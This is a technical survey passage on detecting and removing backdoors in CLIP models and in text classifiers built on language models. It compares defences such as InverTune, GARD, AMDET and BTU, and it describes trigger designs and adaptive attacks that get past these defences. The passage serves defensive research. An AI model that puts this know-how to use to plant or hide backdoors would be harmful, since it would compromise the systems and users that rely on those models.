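Fine-tuning on clean pictures weakens an unknown trigger only as a side effect. A defender can target the trigger more directly by searching for a change that affects the model in the same way, then training the model to ignore it. Gradients guide the search by showing which small changes to a picture move its vector the most, so the search needs far fewer clean pictures than CleanCLIP or PAR.

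InverTune and CLIP-Inspector identify the class the attacker chose and reconstruct a trigger that makes the model predict it. GARD needs neither the class nor the trigger. It looks for any small change to a picture that distorts its vector and trains the encoder to resist it.

### InverTune

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, describes a three-step method for a defender who has the model and 50,000 ImageNet pictures but no poisoned data.

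The first step finds the target. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change, such as a patch, that makes a model misclassify almost any picture containing it. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer to provoke is often the attacker's target. The defender optimises such a perturbation and picks the class whose share of the predictions grows most:

$$
y_t = \arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)
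$$

Sun and colleagues planted six backdoors with "mushroom" as the target, and this rule found the target every time. The model poisoned with BadCLIP labelled 6 of 50,000 pictures as mushrooms before the perturbation and 48,623 afterwards. The signal was weakest for BadEncoder, an attack that trains the image encoder directly to respond to a white patch. The number of pictures labelled as mushrooms rose from 422 to 2,522, while the number for the runner-up, "pillow", rose from 94 to 384. This method needs only one search, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one for every class.

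The rule still needs a list of classes to choose from. In the model with the warp trigger, "mushroom" and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained almost equally. Sun and colleagues conclude that if the target is missing from the list, a similar class on the list would show up instead. That may be true for a type of mushroom, but a person's name has no similar class in ImageNet. All four targets they tried were on the list, so they did not test this case. The rule also returns a class for every model, including a clean one.

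The perturbation itself is a poor copy of the trigger. Pictures with the perturbation and pictures with the trigger form separate clusters, although both lie near the target's caption. The second step therefore rebuilds a trigger for the chosen class, using a mask $m$ and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse, but with a loss suited to CLIP:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{inver}} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+\lambda_4\|m\|_1
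$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is a contrastive loss that falls as the altered picture's vector approaches that of the target caption and moves away from those of other classes' captions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ is the distance between the vectors of the altered and original pictures, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ measures how different the two pictures look, and the last term keeps the mask small.

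The rebuilt triggers had attack success rates (ASR) of 76% to 91%, compared with 80% to 98% for the real ones. The rebuilt warp trigger reached 90.81%, but no fixed pattern can reproduce a warp, so it must be a substitute with a similar effect. A large enough pattern can often make even a clean model predict a chosen class, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove that the search has found the backdoor. Training the model against the rebuilt trigger provides better evidence.

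That is the third step. The defender compares each layer's average activations with and without the rebuilt trigger, and selects the layers where the relative difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In a ResNet-50 encoder, only the last of four stages qualified, with a difference of 1.38 against 0.18 or less in the others. A clustering algorithm then splits the neurons of each selected layer into two groups, and the defender retrains only the group that reacts more strongly:

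$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}} = \sum_{i\in\text{critical}}\big\|a^i_{\text{clean}}-a^i_{\text{triggered}}\big\|_2^2+\beta\,\big\|s(x,y)-s_{\text{orig}}(x,y)\big\|_2^2
$$

Here $a^i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $s$ and $s_{\text{orig}}$ are the similarities between picture $x$ and caption $y$ in the tuned and the original model. The first term makes the selected neurons respond in the same way with and without the trigger. A neuron that gives the same output for every picture would satisfy it perfectly, which is why the second term matters. With $\beta=0$, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. With $\beta=0.5$ and a single batch of 64 clean pictures, the method gave these ASRs on ImageNet:

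| Attack (ResNet-50) | Undefended | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 87.73% | 3.87% | 6.03% | 0.02% |
| Faint overlay | 96.35% | 11.38% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Wave pattern | 82.57% | 9.89% | 22.94% | 0.28% |
| Warp | 96.18% | 10.94% | 4.51% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 0.19% | 2.27% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 21.16% | 17.78% | 0.49% |

Clean accuracy after InverTune was between 53.5% and 56.1%. The comparison probably understates PAR's performance, because Sun and colleagues cut its peak learning rate to a sixth of the original value when the original did not reproduce PAR's published results on their larger dataset.

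They also skipped the second step and tuned the model against the perturbation from the first step. The average ASR was 53.21%, and the faint overlay still worked 89.92% of the time. InverTune therefore depends on a good reconstruction, which depends on having the right target.

### When the search picks the wrong target

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, showed that InverTune can identify the wrong target. They first planted a BadCLIP backdoor with "banana" as its target. InverTune's adversarial patch made the model classify 76.34% of images as "banana", so InverTune identified the target correctly. When they replaced the attack's local patch with a trigger spread over the whole image and kept everything else the same, InverTune identified "screen" as the target, with 72.95% of the predictions.

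Cleaning the model against "screen" lowered the ASR only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When the researchers supplied "banana" by hand, the same procedure lowered it to 3.45%. Clean accuracy was 54.59% in both cases, so a defender, who can measure only clean accuracy, could not have detected the mistake.

InverTune also misidentified the target of BadVision, an attack that makes a faint, optimised change to the whole picture. It chose "maraca" instead of "mushroom" and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 55.70%.

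Wang, Cai and colleagues blame the mismatch between a local search patch and a spread-out trigger. This explanation can't apply to every spread-out trigger, because InverTune found the right target for the overlay, the wave pattern and the warp in Sun and colleagues' tests. Both failures involved triggers that the attacker had optimised. An obvious remedy is to repeat the first step with a perturbation that covers the whole picture, then clean the model against both candidates. BadVision's target gained more than any other class under a whole-picture perturbation, but ranked 218th out of 1,000 under a patch.

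### CLIP-Inspector

A defender who doesn't know the backdoor's target class can rebuild a trigger for every class, if each search takes little compute. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt-tuned CLIP models. Prompt tuning freezes both encoders and trains a small network that turns each picture into a few extra token vectors for the class captions. Companies can outsource this training, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in the small network.

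With such a backdoor, the trigger hardly changes the picture's own vector. It makes the small network produce nearly the same tokens for every triggered picture, and those tokens shift the caption vectors in favour of the target. The attacker does not modify the image encoder, so cleaning it would not repair the compromised part.

For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for a faint change $\delta$ that turns unrelated pictures into that class:

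$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]
$$

Here $l_c$ is the similarity between the picture and the caption for class $c$, and $\epsilon=4/255$ means that no colour value may change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The loss compares the class only with the other class that has the highest similarity. The search needs 1,000 unlabelled pictures and about 32 steps per class, and scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100 GPU. CLIP-Inspector gives each class a single score, which is higher when its rebuilt trigger has a high success rate and a low loss. It flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average.

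It correctly judged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and 9 of the 10 clean ones. The three errors came from datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, whose classes the models could barely tell apart. The 50 candidate classes always included the real target, which a defender can ensure only by scanning every class.

If the 50 scores in a clean model followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed the threshold of two standard deviations about two times in three. There was only one false alarm among the ten clean models, which suggests that real scores exceed the threshold less often, but ten models is a small sample. Jindal and colleagues recommend using known clean and poisoned models to set the threshold where possible.

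To repair a flagged model, the defender adds the rebuilt trigger to clean labelled images and fine-tunes the model on them, keeping the correct labels. Over five attacks, this reduced the average ASR from 84.37% to 6.10% and left accuracy at about 81%. One of the five was an adaptive attack, designed to make the backdoor ignore approximations of its trigger. This design weakened the attack considerably, and its ASR before repair was only 64.35%. CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoor reliably, and the repair lowered the ASR to 4.23%.

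*Neural Antidote* (2025) also builds substitute triggers but uses them to train each class's text prompt. This protects classification that uses those prompts, but probably gives little protection to someone who searches for pictures with their own captions.

### Taking the trigger from the training data

A defender who holds the poisoned training set can search it for the trigger instead of reconstructing the trigger. In *Unlearning Backdoor Threats*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a training platform that can inspect its customers' data and models. Their method uses a clean CLIP model to flag the pairs whose picture and caption match worst, as Bansal and colleagues' version of anti-backdoor learning does. Most flagged pairs are harmless, so they add a second filter.

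They fine-tune the poisoned model to match the flagged pictures to their captions even more strongly, while training normally on the rest of the data. The loss is

$$
\frac{1}{|D_{\text{susp}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{susp}}}\big[S(I_i,T_i)-1\big]^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{normal}})
$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity and $D_{\text{susp}}$ the flagged set, about 1% of the data. This is the version in a longer paper on the method, *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024). The first paper prints $+1$ in place of $-1$, which would push the similarities the wrong way. Poisoned pairs already have a shortcut from trigger to caption, so they should end up with the highest similarities, and the defender keeps only those.

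The last stage lowers the similarity between the picture and caption in each of these pairs. To preserve useful knowledge, the defender estimates how much each caption token contributes to the backdoor and limits the unlearning to selected tokens. Recombining pictures and captions provides more examples. The tests used a ViT-B/32 model and 1,500 poisoned pairs in a set of 500,000.

| Attack | Undefended | CleanCLIP | Without token selection | Full method |
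|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 80.92% | 14.6% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Overlay | 97.99% | 2.24% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Wave pattern | 90.90% | 48.48% | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| Hidden per-image pattern | 66.22% | 15.53% | 4.33% | 2.81% |

Clean accuracy fell by about two points at most. Token selection, which gives the method its name, makes little difference, so the benefit must come mainly from finding real poisoned examples. The method could therefore fail on poison that its first filter misses. That filter catches only pairs that look mismatched to a clean model, so it would probably miss label-consistent poison and perhaps BadCLIP, neither of which the tests included.

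### GARD

GARD uses adversarial changes without trying to identify a target. Wang, Cai and colleagues first checked whether such changes expose a backdoor. They made two kinds of change to each of 256 pictures, a faint one covering the whole picture and a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. They optimised each change to move the picture's vector as far as possible from its original position.

In the BadVision model, the whole-picture change raised the probability of the attacker's target by 30.61 percentage points, and the patch raised it by 0.03. In a BadCLIP model, the patch raised it by 3.43 points and the whole-picture change by 0.11. The 3.43-point gain is small, but no other class gained more, even though the real trigger was half as wide as the patch and sat in a corner. A defender therefore needs to match only the trigger's general type, not its size or position.

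GARD turns this check into a training method. For each clean picture $x$ in a batch, it computes a whole-picture change $\delta$ and a patch $p$, each in six gradient steps:

$$
\delta^\star=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\big[1-\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))\big],\qquad
p^\star=\arg\max_{p}\big[1-\cos(f(\mathcal{P}(x,p)),f(x))\big]
$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $\mathcal{P}(x,p)$ is the picture with the patch pasted in its centre. The encoder then learns to undo the damage. For each kind of altered picture $x^q$, where $q$ is $g$ for the global change and $p$ for the patch, the loss is

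$$
\mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x_i^q),\,\text{sg}[f(x_i)]\big)\Big],\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cm}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_g+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p
$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cm}}$ is the usual contrastive loss on clean pictures and captions. The symbol $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the clean picture's vector as fixed, so the altered picture has to move towards it and not the other way round.

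PAR drives clean images away from their old vectors, which is almost the opposite of what GARD does. GARD relies on those vectors because an attacker has to leave clean behaviour intact to avoid detection. GARD also computes new adversarial perturbations for every batch, whereas InverTune's failed shortcut trained against one fixed perturbation. This may explain why adversarial perturbations work in GARD without reconstructing the trigger.

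#### Results

Wang, Cai and colleagues used 20,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, each with a caption of the form "a photo of a ...". They tested six attacks on two image encoders, and GARD brought the attack success rate below 1% in all 12 combinations.

| Attack | ViT-B/32: PAR | InverTune | GARD | ResNet-50: PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 41.16% | 6.10% | 0.10% | 0.97% | 5.61% | 0.11% |
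| Overlay | 0.08% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Wave pattern | 43.16% | 9.91% | 0.88% | 0.17% | 4.86% | 0.45% |
| BadEncoder | 0.07% | 0.49% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 1.04% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | 19.59% | 4.70% | 0.82% | 2.50% | 6.06% | 0.03% |
| BadVision | 11.81% | 55.70% | 0.63% | 2.10% | 33.45% | 0.05% |

The figures for rival methods need some caution because they vary between tests. After InverTune, BadCLIP's success rate on a ResNet-50 was 0.49% in the developers' own tests and 6.06% here. For PAR against BadCLIP on the same type of encoder, three teams have reported 30.4%, 17.78% and 2.50%. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods, though GARD kept its lead when its rivals used the same 20,000 pictures.

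Clean accuracy was between 57.6% and 61.7% on ViT-B/32, close to that of the poisoned models. This slightly overstates GARD's performance, because it trained on the same ImageNet classes used in the test. In a retrieval test, for which GARD trained on 20,000 captioned web pictures, the ASR was at most 2.56%. Clean retrieval fell by two to five points for five of the attacks and by almost eight for the wave pattern.

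Removing one part of the loss at a time shows what each contributes on ViT-B/32:

| Training loss | ASR, BadCLIP (patch) | ASR, BadVision (whole picture) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 99.90% | 73.87% |
| Contrastive and patch | 0.31% | 36.63% |
| Contrastive and whole-picture | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| All three | 0.82% | 0.63% |

Each kind of change protects against its own type of trigger and much less against the other. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only faint changes to the whole picture, fits this pattern. On the ResNet-50, it left BadCLIP with an ASR of 76.58%. The result also limits how far GARD's evidence extends, because none of the six attacks used a warp, which is neither a patch nor a faint change in colour values.

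#### How much clean data GARD needs

GARD still needs thousands of clean pictures, especially against BadVision.

| Clean pictures | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.62% | 87.59% |
| 5,000 | 3.75% | 61.10% |
| 10,000 | 2.10% | 15.91% |
| 20,000 | 0.82% | 0.63% |

Shorter training may explain some of this. Ten passes over 1,000 pictures in batches of 64 take about 160 updates, compared with more than 3,000 for 20,000 pictures. A defender with few pictures could try training for longer.

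The pictures also have to be clean. Adding a single BadCLIP picture with the target's label to the 20,000 raised the final ASR from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two raised it to 68.68% and twenty to 98.80%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 60%. However, checking 20,000 pictures by hand is conceivable, unlike checking 250,000. The set doesn't have to include the attacker's target class, since the ASR was 0.03% without any pictures of it.

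#### Attacks designed to survive GARD

Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested GARD against an attacker with full knowledge of its procedure, loss and settings. They built two adaptive strategies and applied each to BadCLIP and BadVision on ViT-B/32. The four resulting backdoors had ASRs of 97% to almost 100% before the defence. GARD reduced these to between 0.01% and 0.76% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. These results are encouraging, but GARD's developers designed the attacks themselves, and an outsider might find a better one.

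### Triggers in the text encoder

All these searches alter images. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of CLIP backdoors, distinguishes attacks on encoder representations, attacks on the link between image and text, and attacks that enter through text. For instance, a poisoned text encoder could map any caption containing "zzzz" to the vector for "cat". Image generators and search systems that reuse the encoder would have the same fault.

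Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found a sign of such triggers in the encoder's output vectors. The vectors for different tokens stay distinct in an ordinary caption but become nearly alike in a triggered one, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. This appears to happen because the other tokens, which normally attend mostly to the marker that opens the text, attend instead to the trigger, which then outweighs everything else.

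Their detector, AMDET, uses this sign to get around the problem that words can't change in small steps. It doesn't look for a word at all. It optimises a free vector $v$ in the space of token embeddings and inserts it into 4,000 ordinary captions. For each caption $P$, with $\hat P$ the same caption after the insertion, the loss is

$$
-\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f(\hat P)_i,f(\hat P)_j\big)+\lambda\cos\big(f(P),f(\hat P)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(f(\hat P),f_{\text{anchor}}(\hat P)\big)
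$$

The first term makes the token vectors alike, and the second moves the output away from that of the original caption. The third steers the search toward behaviour that a trusted model $f_{\text{anchor}}$, such as the official CLIP release, doesn't share. Without the third term, AMDET detected no backdoors, so the defender needs a related model they trust.

OpenAI's official CLIP model also contains such vectors. When one was inserted, an image generator produced almost the same picture whatever the rest of the caption described. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call these natural backdoors and attribute them to the same kind of weakness that universal adversarial perturbations exploit. AMDET distinguishes them from planted backdoors by examining how the loss changes around $v$. Planted backdoors lie in smooth, symmetric basins of the loss surface, while natural ones lie where the surface is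 irregular.

On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET found 88.89% of the backdoors, and 91.87% of its alarms were correct. Each scan took about five and a half minutes. Recall stayed at 96% or more when the attacker trained the backdoor to suppress the telltale similarity. The 91.87% depends on half of the models being backdoored. The results for standard CLIP imply false alarms on about 13% of clean models. At that rate, if only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, roughly one alarm in fifteen would be real.

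AMDET detects backdoors but doesn't remove them. The vector it finds could perhaps replace the trigger in fine-tuning, as CLIP-Inspector's reconstructed triggers do for images, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Where the backdoor sits

GARD probably needs two kinds of change because different kinds of trigger affect different parts of the encoder. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each picture's vector into a sum of contributions from the attention heads and from the small networks that follow them in each layer. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, almost all of them in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole picture mainly affected the small networks in several late layers.

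This makes sense given how a transformer works. A patch trigger occupies only a few image positions, so attention has to carry its influence to the position the encoder reads out. A trigger spread across the whole image can also act through the MLP layers, which can respond to it at every position. Training that corrects one of these routes may leave the other intact.

Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as recording colour or location, even in a poisoned model, so resetting the whole layer would remove useful functions. A method by He and colleagues instead detects the affected heads while the model is in use, then either repairs their contributions or rejects pictures that affect too many of them. Both options require access to the model's internal activations.

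### Filtering pictures when the model is out of reach

With query-only access, a defender can change only the pictures. CLIPGuard, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, processes each one before the model's answer counts:

1. It divides the picture into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the picture's vector moves.
2. In the cells with the largest effect, a segmentation model outlines separate regions.
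3. CLIPGuard paints over each region with plausible background and measures two things: how far the vector moves, and how much the picture's similarity to its best-matching captions drops.
4. If a weighted sum of the two exceeds a threshold, the repainted version replaces the region.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, CLIPGuard reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.80% to 2.13% and clean accuracy from 58.60% to 55.34%. On STL-10, a set of small pictures, it cut the average ASR of four older attacks from 98.41% to 3.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid because the main object in a clean picture also has a large effect on the vector, so CLIPGuard may paint over it.

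With a 4-by-4 grid, one attack on the ImageNet subset still worked 10.87% of the time. An 8-by-8 grid lowered this to 3.14% but took about 0.95 seconds per picture, which is slow for a busy service.

CLIPGuard reportedly cut the attack success rate of an overlay covering the whole picture from 99.40% to 5.92%. This result is hard to explain, because repainting a few regions should leave most of the overlay in place, and it needs to be tested independently. Even where the filter works, the backdoor stays in the model, so every new picture has to be filtered.

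## Finding and erasing trigger tokens in a language model's embedding table

Each token has its own row in a language model's embedding table. If a trigger consists of particular tokens, a defender may be able to find their rows and overwrite them without changing the rest of the model.

Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU), by Jiang and colleagues, applies this idea to text classifiers. Like anti-backdoor learning, it is designed for a defender who has the suspect training set. It also needs the embeddings from before training and a small amount of clean data. BTU identifies trigger tokens from how their embedding rows change during training, so a downloaded checkpoint alone isn't enough. The sections "Unlearning a known trigger in a finished language model" and "Removing unknown triggers from generative language models" cover methods for that case.

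### Why trigger tokens move further

Write $E_t$ for the row of token $t$. The gradient that moves this row is a sum over every place where the token occurs:

$$
\nabla_{E_t}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{p:\,x_p=t} g_p(x,y)
$$

Here $x_p$ is the token at position $p$ of the text $x$, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. A word like "film" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so many of its terms cancel. The trigger "cf" occurs only in poisoned reviews, which all have the target label, so its terms mostly point the same way and its row moves steadily in one direction.

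How far a trigger token's embedding moves during poisoned training depends on which other parameters are trained. When training updates every parameter, the transformer layers can learn to respond to the existing embedding of "cf", which hardly needs to move. The embeddings have to move further if they are the only parameters being trained, because the model can then learn the backdoor only through them. Jiang and colleagues compared the two cases in BERT, using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with 10% of the data poisoned. For rare-word triggers, the trigger tokens' embeddings moved almost 0.1 further than those of other tokens when only the embedding table was trained, and only 0.01 further when all parameters were trained.

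The first figure may be somewhat too high, because the axis of the published chart for rare words has labels only up to 0.05. The other charts suggest that the signal varies widely between triggers, since their axes have labels up to 0.10 for an inserted sentence, 0.03 for a biblical writing style and 0.010 for a sentence structure. A syntactic trigger therefore changes the embedding table much less than an inserted sentence does.

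### Three rounds of detection

BTU measures the distance $s_t=\|E'_t-E_t\|_2$ between each row before and after training, and does so three times:

1. The defender trains only the embedding table of the full model on the suspect data and flags the tokens that moved furthest.
2. The defender removes the transformer layers, keeps the table and the classification head, trains the table again and flags the tokens that moved furthest.
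3. The defender deletes the tokens flagged in round 2 from the data and repeats round 2.

The suspect set is the union of the three lists. Round 2 leaves out the transformer layers, so the model can do little more than add up evidence from single words, and any word that predicts a label on its own should stand out. The head presumably reads some combination of all the token vectors, because without those layers the vector at the opening marker would be the same for every text. Round 3 is for triggers made of several tokens. Once the strongest token is removed from the data, training has to rely on the others, and their embedding rows move further than before.

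Each round of BTU flags the "top α%" of the vocabulary, with α set to 0.05. Taken literally, this means 0.05% of BERT's 30,522 tokens, or 15 tokens. However, Jiang and colleagues also say that α lies between 0 and 1, which suggests a fraction, and 0.05 of the vocabulary would be 1,526 tokens. Over three rounds, BTU would erase at most 45 tokens under the first reading and up to 4,578, or 15% of the vocabulary, under the second. The first reading fits better with their remark that BTU replaces only a small number of tokens. Anyone reimplementing the method should take the number from the published code, because the two versions would do very different amounts of damage.

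### Replacing part of each row

Overwriting a suspect row completely would also delete whatever the token legitimately means. BTU therefore replaces only the dimensions that changed a lot. It first computes the average distance that rows moved, over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$
\bar d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{V}}\|E'_t-E_t\|_2
$$

For each suspect token $t$ and each dimension $i$, the repaired value is then

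$$
E^{c}_{t,i}=\begin{cases}E'_{t,i} & \text{if } |E'_{t,i}-E_{t,i}|<\bar d\\[2pt] E'_{\text{pad},i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where "pad" is the padding token, a filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long and carries no meaning. The formulas reuse the symbol for the table from round 1, but the accompanying diagram shows the repair taking place in the trained, backdoored model. Afterwards, the defender fine-tunes the model on a little clean data to recover lost accuracy.

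#### A toy vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary has eight tokens, and an attacker inserts "cf tq" into negative film reviews and relabels them as positive. The defender flags one token per round. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Moved in round 1 | Moved in round 2 | Moved in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| padding | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| when | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
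| dull | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| moving | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| tq | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| cf | 0.10 | 0.15 | deleted |

The first two rounds flag "cf". After "cf" is removed from the data, "tq" is the only remaining sign of the poisoned label, so its embedding moves further and round 3 flags it. If the trigger had been "cf" alone, round 3 would have flagged "dull", a word the classifier needs.

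Now suppose each row has four dimensions and the trained model shows the same movements as round 1. The average distance is $0.29/8\approx0.036$, and the repair of "cf" looks like this:

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" before training | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "cf" after training | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Size of change | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
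| Padding token | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| "cf" after repair | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.31 |

The first and third dimensions changed by more than 0.036, so they take the padding token's values. The other two stay as they were.

The example works because it has only four dimensions. The rule compares the change in one dimension with an average distance between whole rows, and a distance over many dimensions is much larger than the typical change in any one. If "cf" moved by 0.10 in BERT, whose rows have 768 dimensions, and the change were spread evenly, each dimension would change by $0.10/\sqrt{768}\approx0.0036$. That is a tenth of the cutoff, so BTU would replace nothing.

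BTU works in practice, so something must make the cutoff smaller or the changes more uneven. Most of the vocabulary may never occur in a small dataset, which would leave most rows almost unchanged and lower the average. The code may also average over individual dimensions, contrary to the formula. This is another detail to take from the code rather than the paper.

### Results on text classifiers

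Jiang and colleagues tested BTU on BERT using SST-2, OLID (social-media posts labelled offensive or not) and AG News (headlines in four categories). They used four kinds of trigger: rare words such as "cf", "tq" and "bb"; the phrase "I watched a 3D movie"; biblical style; and a fixed sentence structure. BTU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 10% on all three datasets for the rare words and the phrase.

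Syntactic triggers were the hardest to remove, with ASRs of 24% and 37% left in the two worst cases. Some of this may be ordinary error, since even an unpoisoned classifier mislabels some sentences that a program has rewritten into an unusual structure. The method was compared with nine other defences, six of which act during training. The other three, ONION, STRIP and RAP, normally screen inputs when the model is in use, and Jiang and colleagues adapted them to training. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the same three methods against a syntactic trigger on SST-2, and the ASR stayed between 93% and 98%. ASRs of 24% and 37% are a real improvement on those results, but the models can hardly be called clean.

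BTU also lowered the ASR on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, with 10% of SST-2 poisoned, and accuracy stayed high. Poisoning 10% of the data makes the trigger easier to detect, because a trigger that appears more often gets more updates that push its embedding row away from the rest. One further test used 0.7%, but a real attacker might use far less, since Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed only a few hundred poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text.

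### Why padding works and restoring does not

The suspect tokens' embeddings can be replaced with padding values or restored to their pretrained values from before the poisoning. In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, padding values reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 4.91%, while restoring the pretrained embeddings left it at 99.88%.

The measurements above suggest why. When all parameters train, the trigger's row barely moves, so most of the backdoor must form in the layers above it. Those layers learn to respond to a vector for "cf" that is close to the original, so restoring the original row leaves the backdoor working. Replacing the row with a padding value gives them a vector they have not learned to associate with the target.

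Zhang and colleagues' earlier method, embedding purification or E-PUR, supports this explanation. It compares a suspect model with the official pretrained version and scores each word by

$$
\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\log\max(f_i,20)}
$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in the word's embedding and $f_i$ its frequency in ordinary text. The division corrects for the fact that common words move further in any training. In one poisoned model, the trigger scored 0.4353 and every other word less than 0.1. E-PUR then resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their pretrained embeddings, which is just the kind of restoration that failed in BTU.

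E-PUR also failed to remove ordinary backdoors when Zhang and colleagues combined it with fine-pruning on SST-2. They tested seven backdoors, all of which started with an ASR of 100%. The four that came from ordinary poisoned training, with a word or a sentence as the trigger, stayed at 100%. The average fell to 62.03% because E-PUR worked well on the other three, in which the attacker had tampered with the trigger's embedding directly. E-PUR restores rows of the embedding table, so it does not remove backdoors stored in the model's layers.

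Jiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends heavily on the trigger tokens' embeddings. The layers do need to receive a recognisable vector, but erasing the embedding doesn't necessarily erase the backdoor. BTU makes the model less able to recognise the trigger, while the learned response may remain in the layers, and there is no particular reason to expect the short fine-tuning at the end to remove it. Anyone who restored the old embedding row might well reactivate the backdoor.

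Tokens other than the trigger might also set off the backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026), which searches the whole vocabulary for triggers in add-ons to image generators, found that most of the tokens close to a trigger in the embedding space could do so. If text classifiers behave the same way, a near neighbour of "cf" could still work after BTU has edited "cf". A defender can check this with little computation by inserting the nearest neighbours of each flagged token into clean texts and seeing whether the labels change.

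An attacker who controls the embedding table can create such substitutes on purpose. The review *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called EmbedX that gives many tokens, including rare words, misspellings and translations, the same embedding vector. Any of them then activates the backdoor, so token-by-token repair would have to catch every one. In tests on four models and six languages, the attack kept a high ASR after further fine-tuning. It falls outside BTU's setting, in which the attacker supplies only data. It matters more for someone who downloads a model, although a group of unrelated tokens with nearly identical rows should be easy to spot.

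### How a token edit can reach a style or a sentence structure

BTU affects style and syntax triggers, even though neither consists of fixed words, because both change which words a text contains. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes the usual syntactic trigger, which rewrites each sentence to open with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, "The plot falls apart" might become "when you watch it, the plot falls apart". Such clauses need an opening word, and Jiang and colleagues found that "when" and "if" recur in the poisoned texts, so these words predict the target label in the training data.

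Style triggers change even more of the text. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how many words a sentence shares with its rewrite in biblical style and found almost no overlap. A model can therefore recognise the style from its typical words, without having to learn anything more abstract about it.

This also suggests why a syntactic backdoor partly survives. BTU alters the embeddings of "when", "if" and the comma, but it doesn't change the order of the clauses, which the transformer layers can still detect. A trigger that changed only word order, and not word frequencies, would probably escape BTU entirely.

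The evidence that these tokens stand out is weaker than it looks. For their charts, Jiang and colleagues chose conjunctions and punctuation marks as the trigger tokens for style and syntax, and compared how far these and other tokens moved. But conjunctions and commas are among the most frequent tokens in any text, and frequent tokens move further even in clean training, which is why E-PUR divides by the logarithm of the frequency. Part of the gap may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor, and measuring the same tokens in a model trained on unpoisoned data would show how much.

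### What the edit costs

Losing "when" and "if" may do little harm to sentiment or topic classification. It matters more in tasks that depend on conditions, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but BTU has no published results on such a task.

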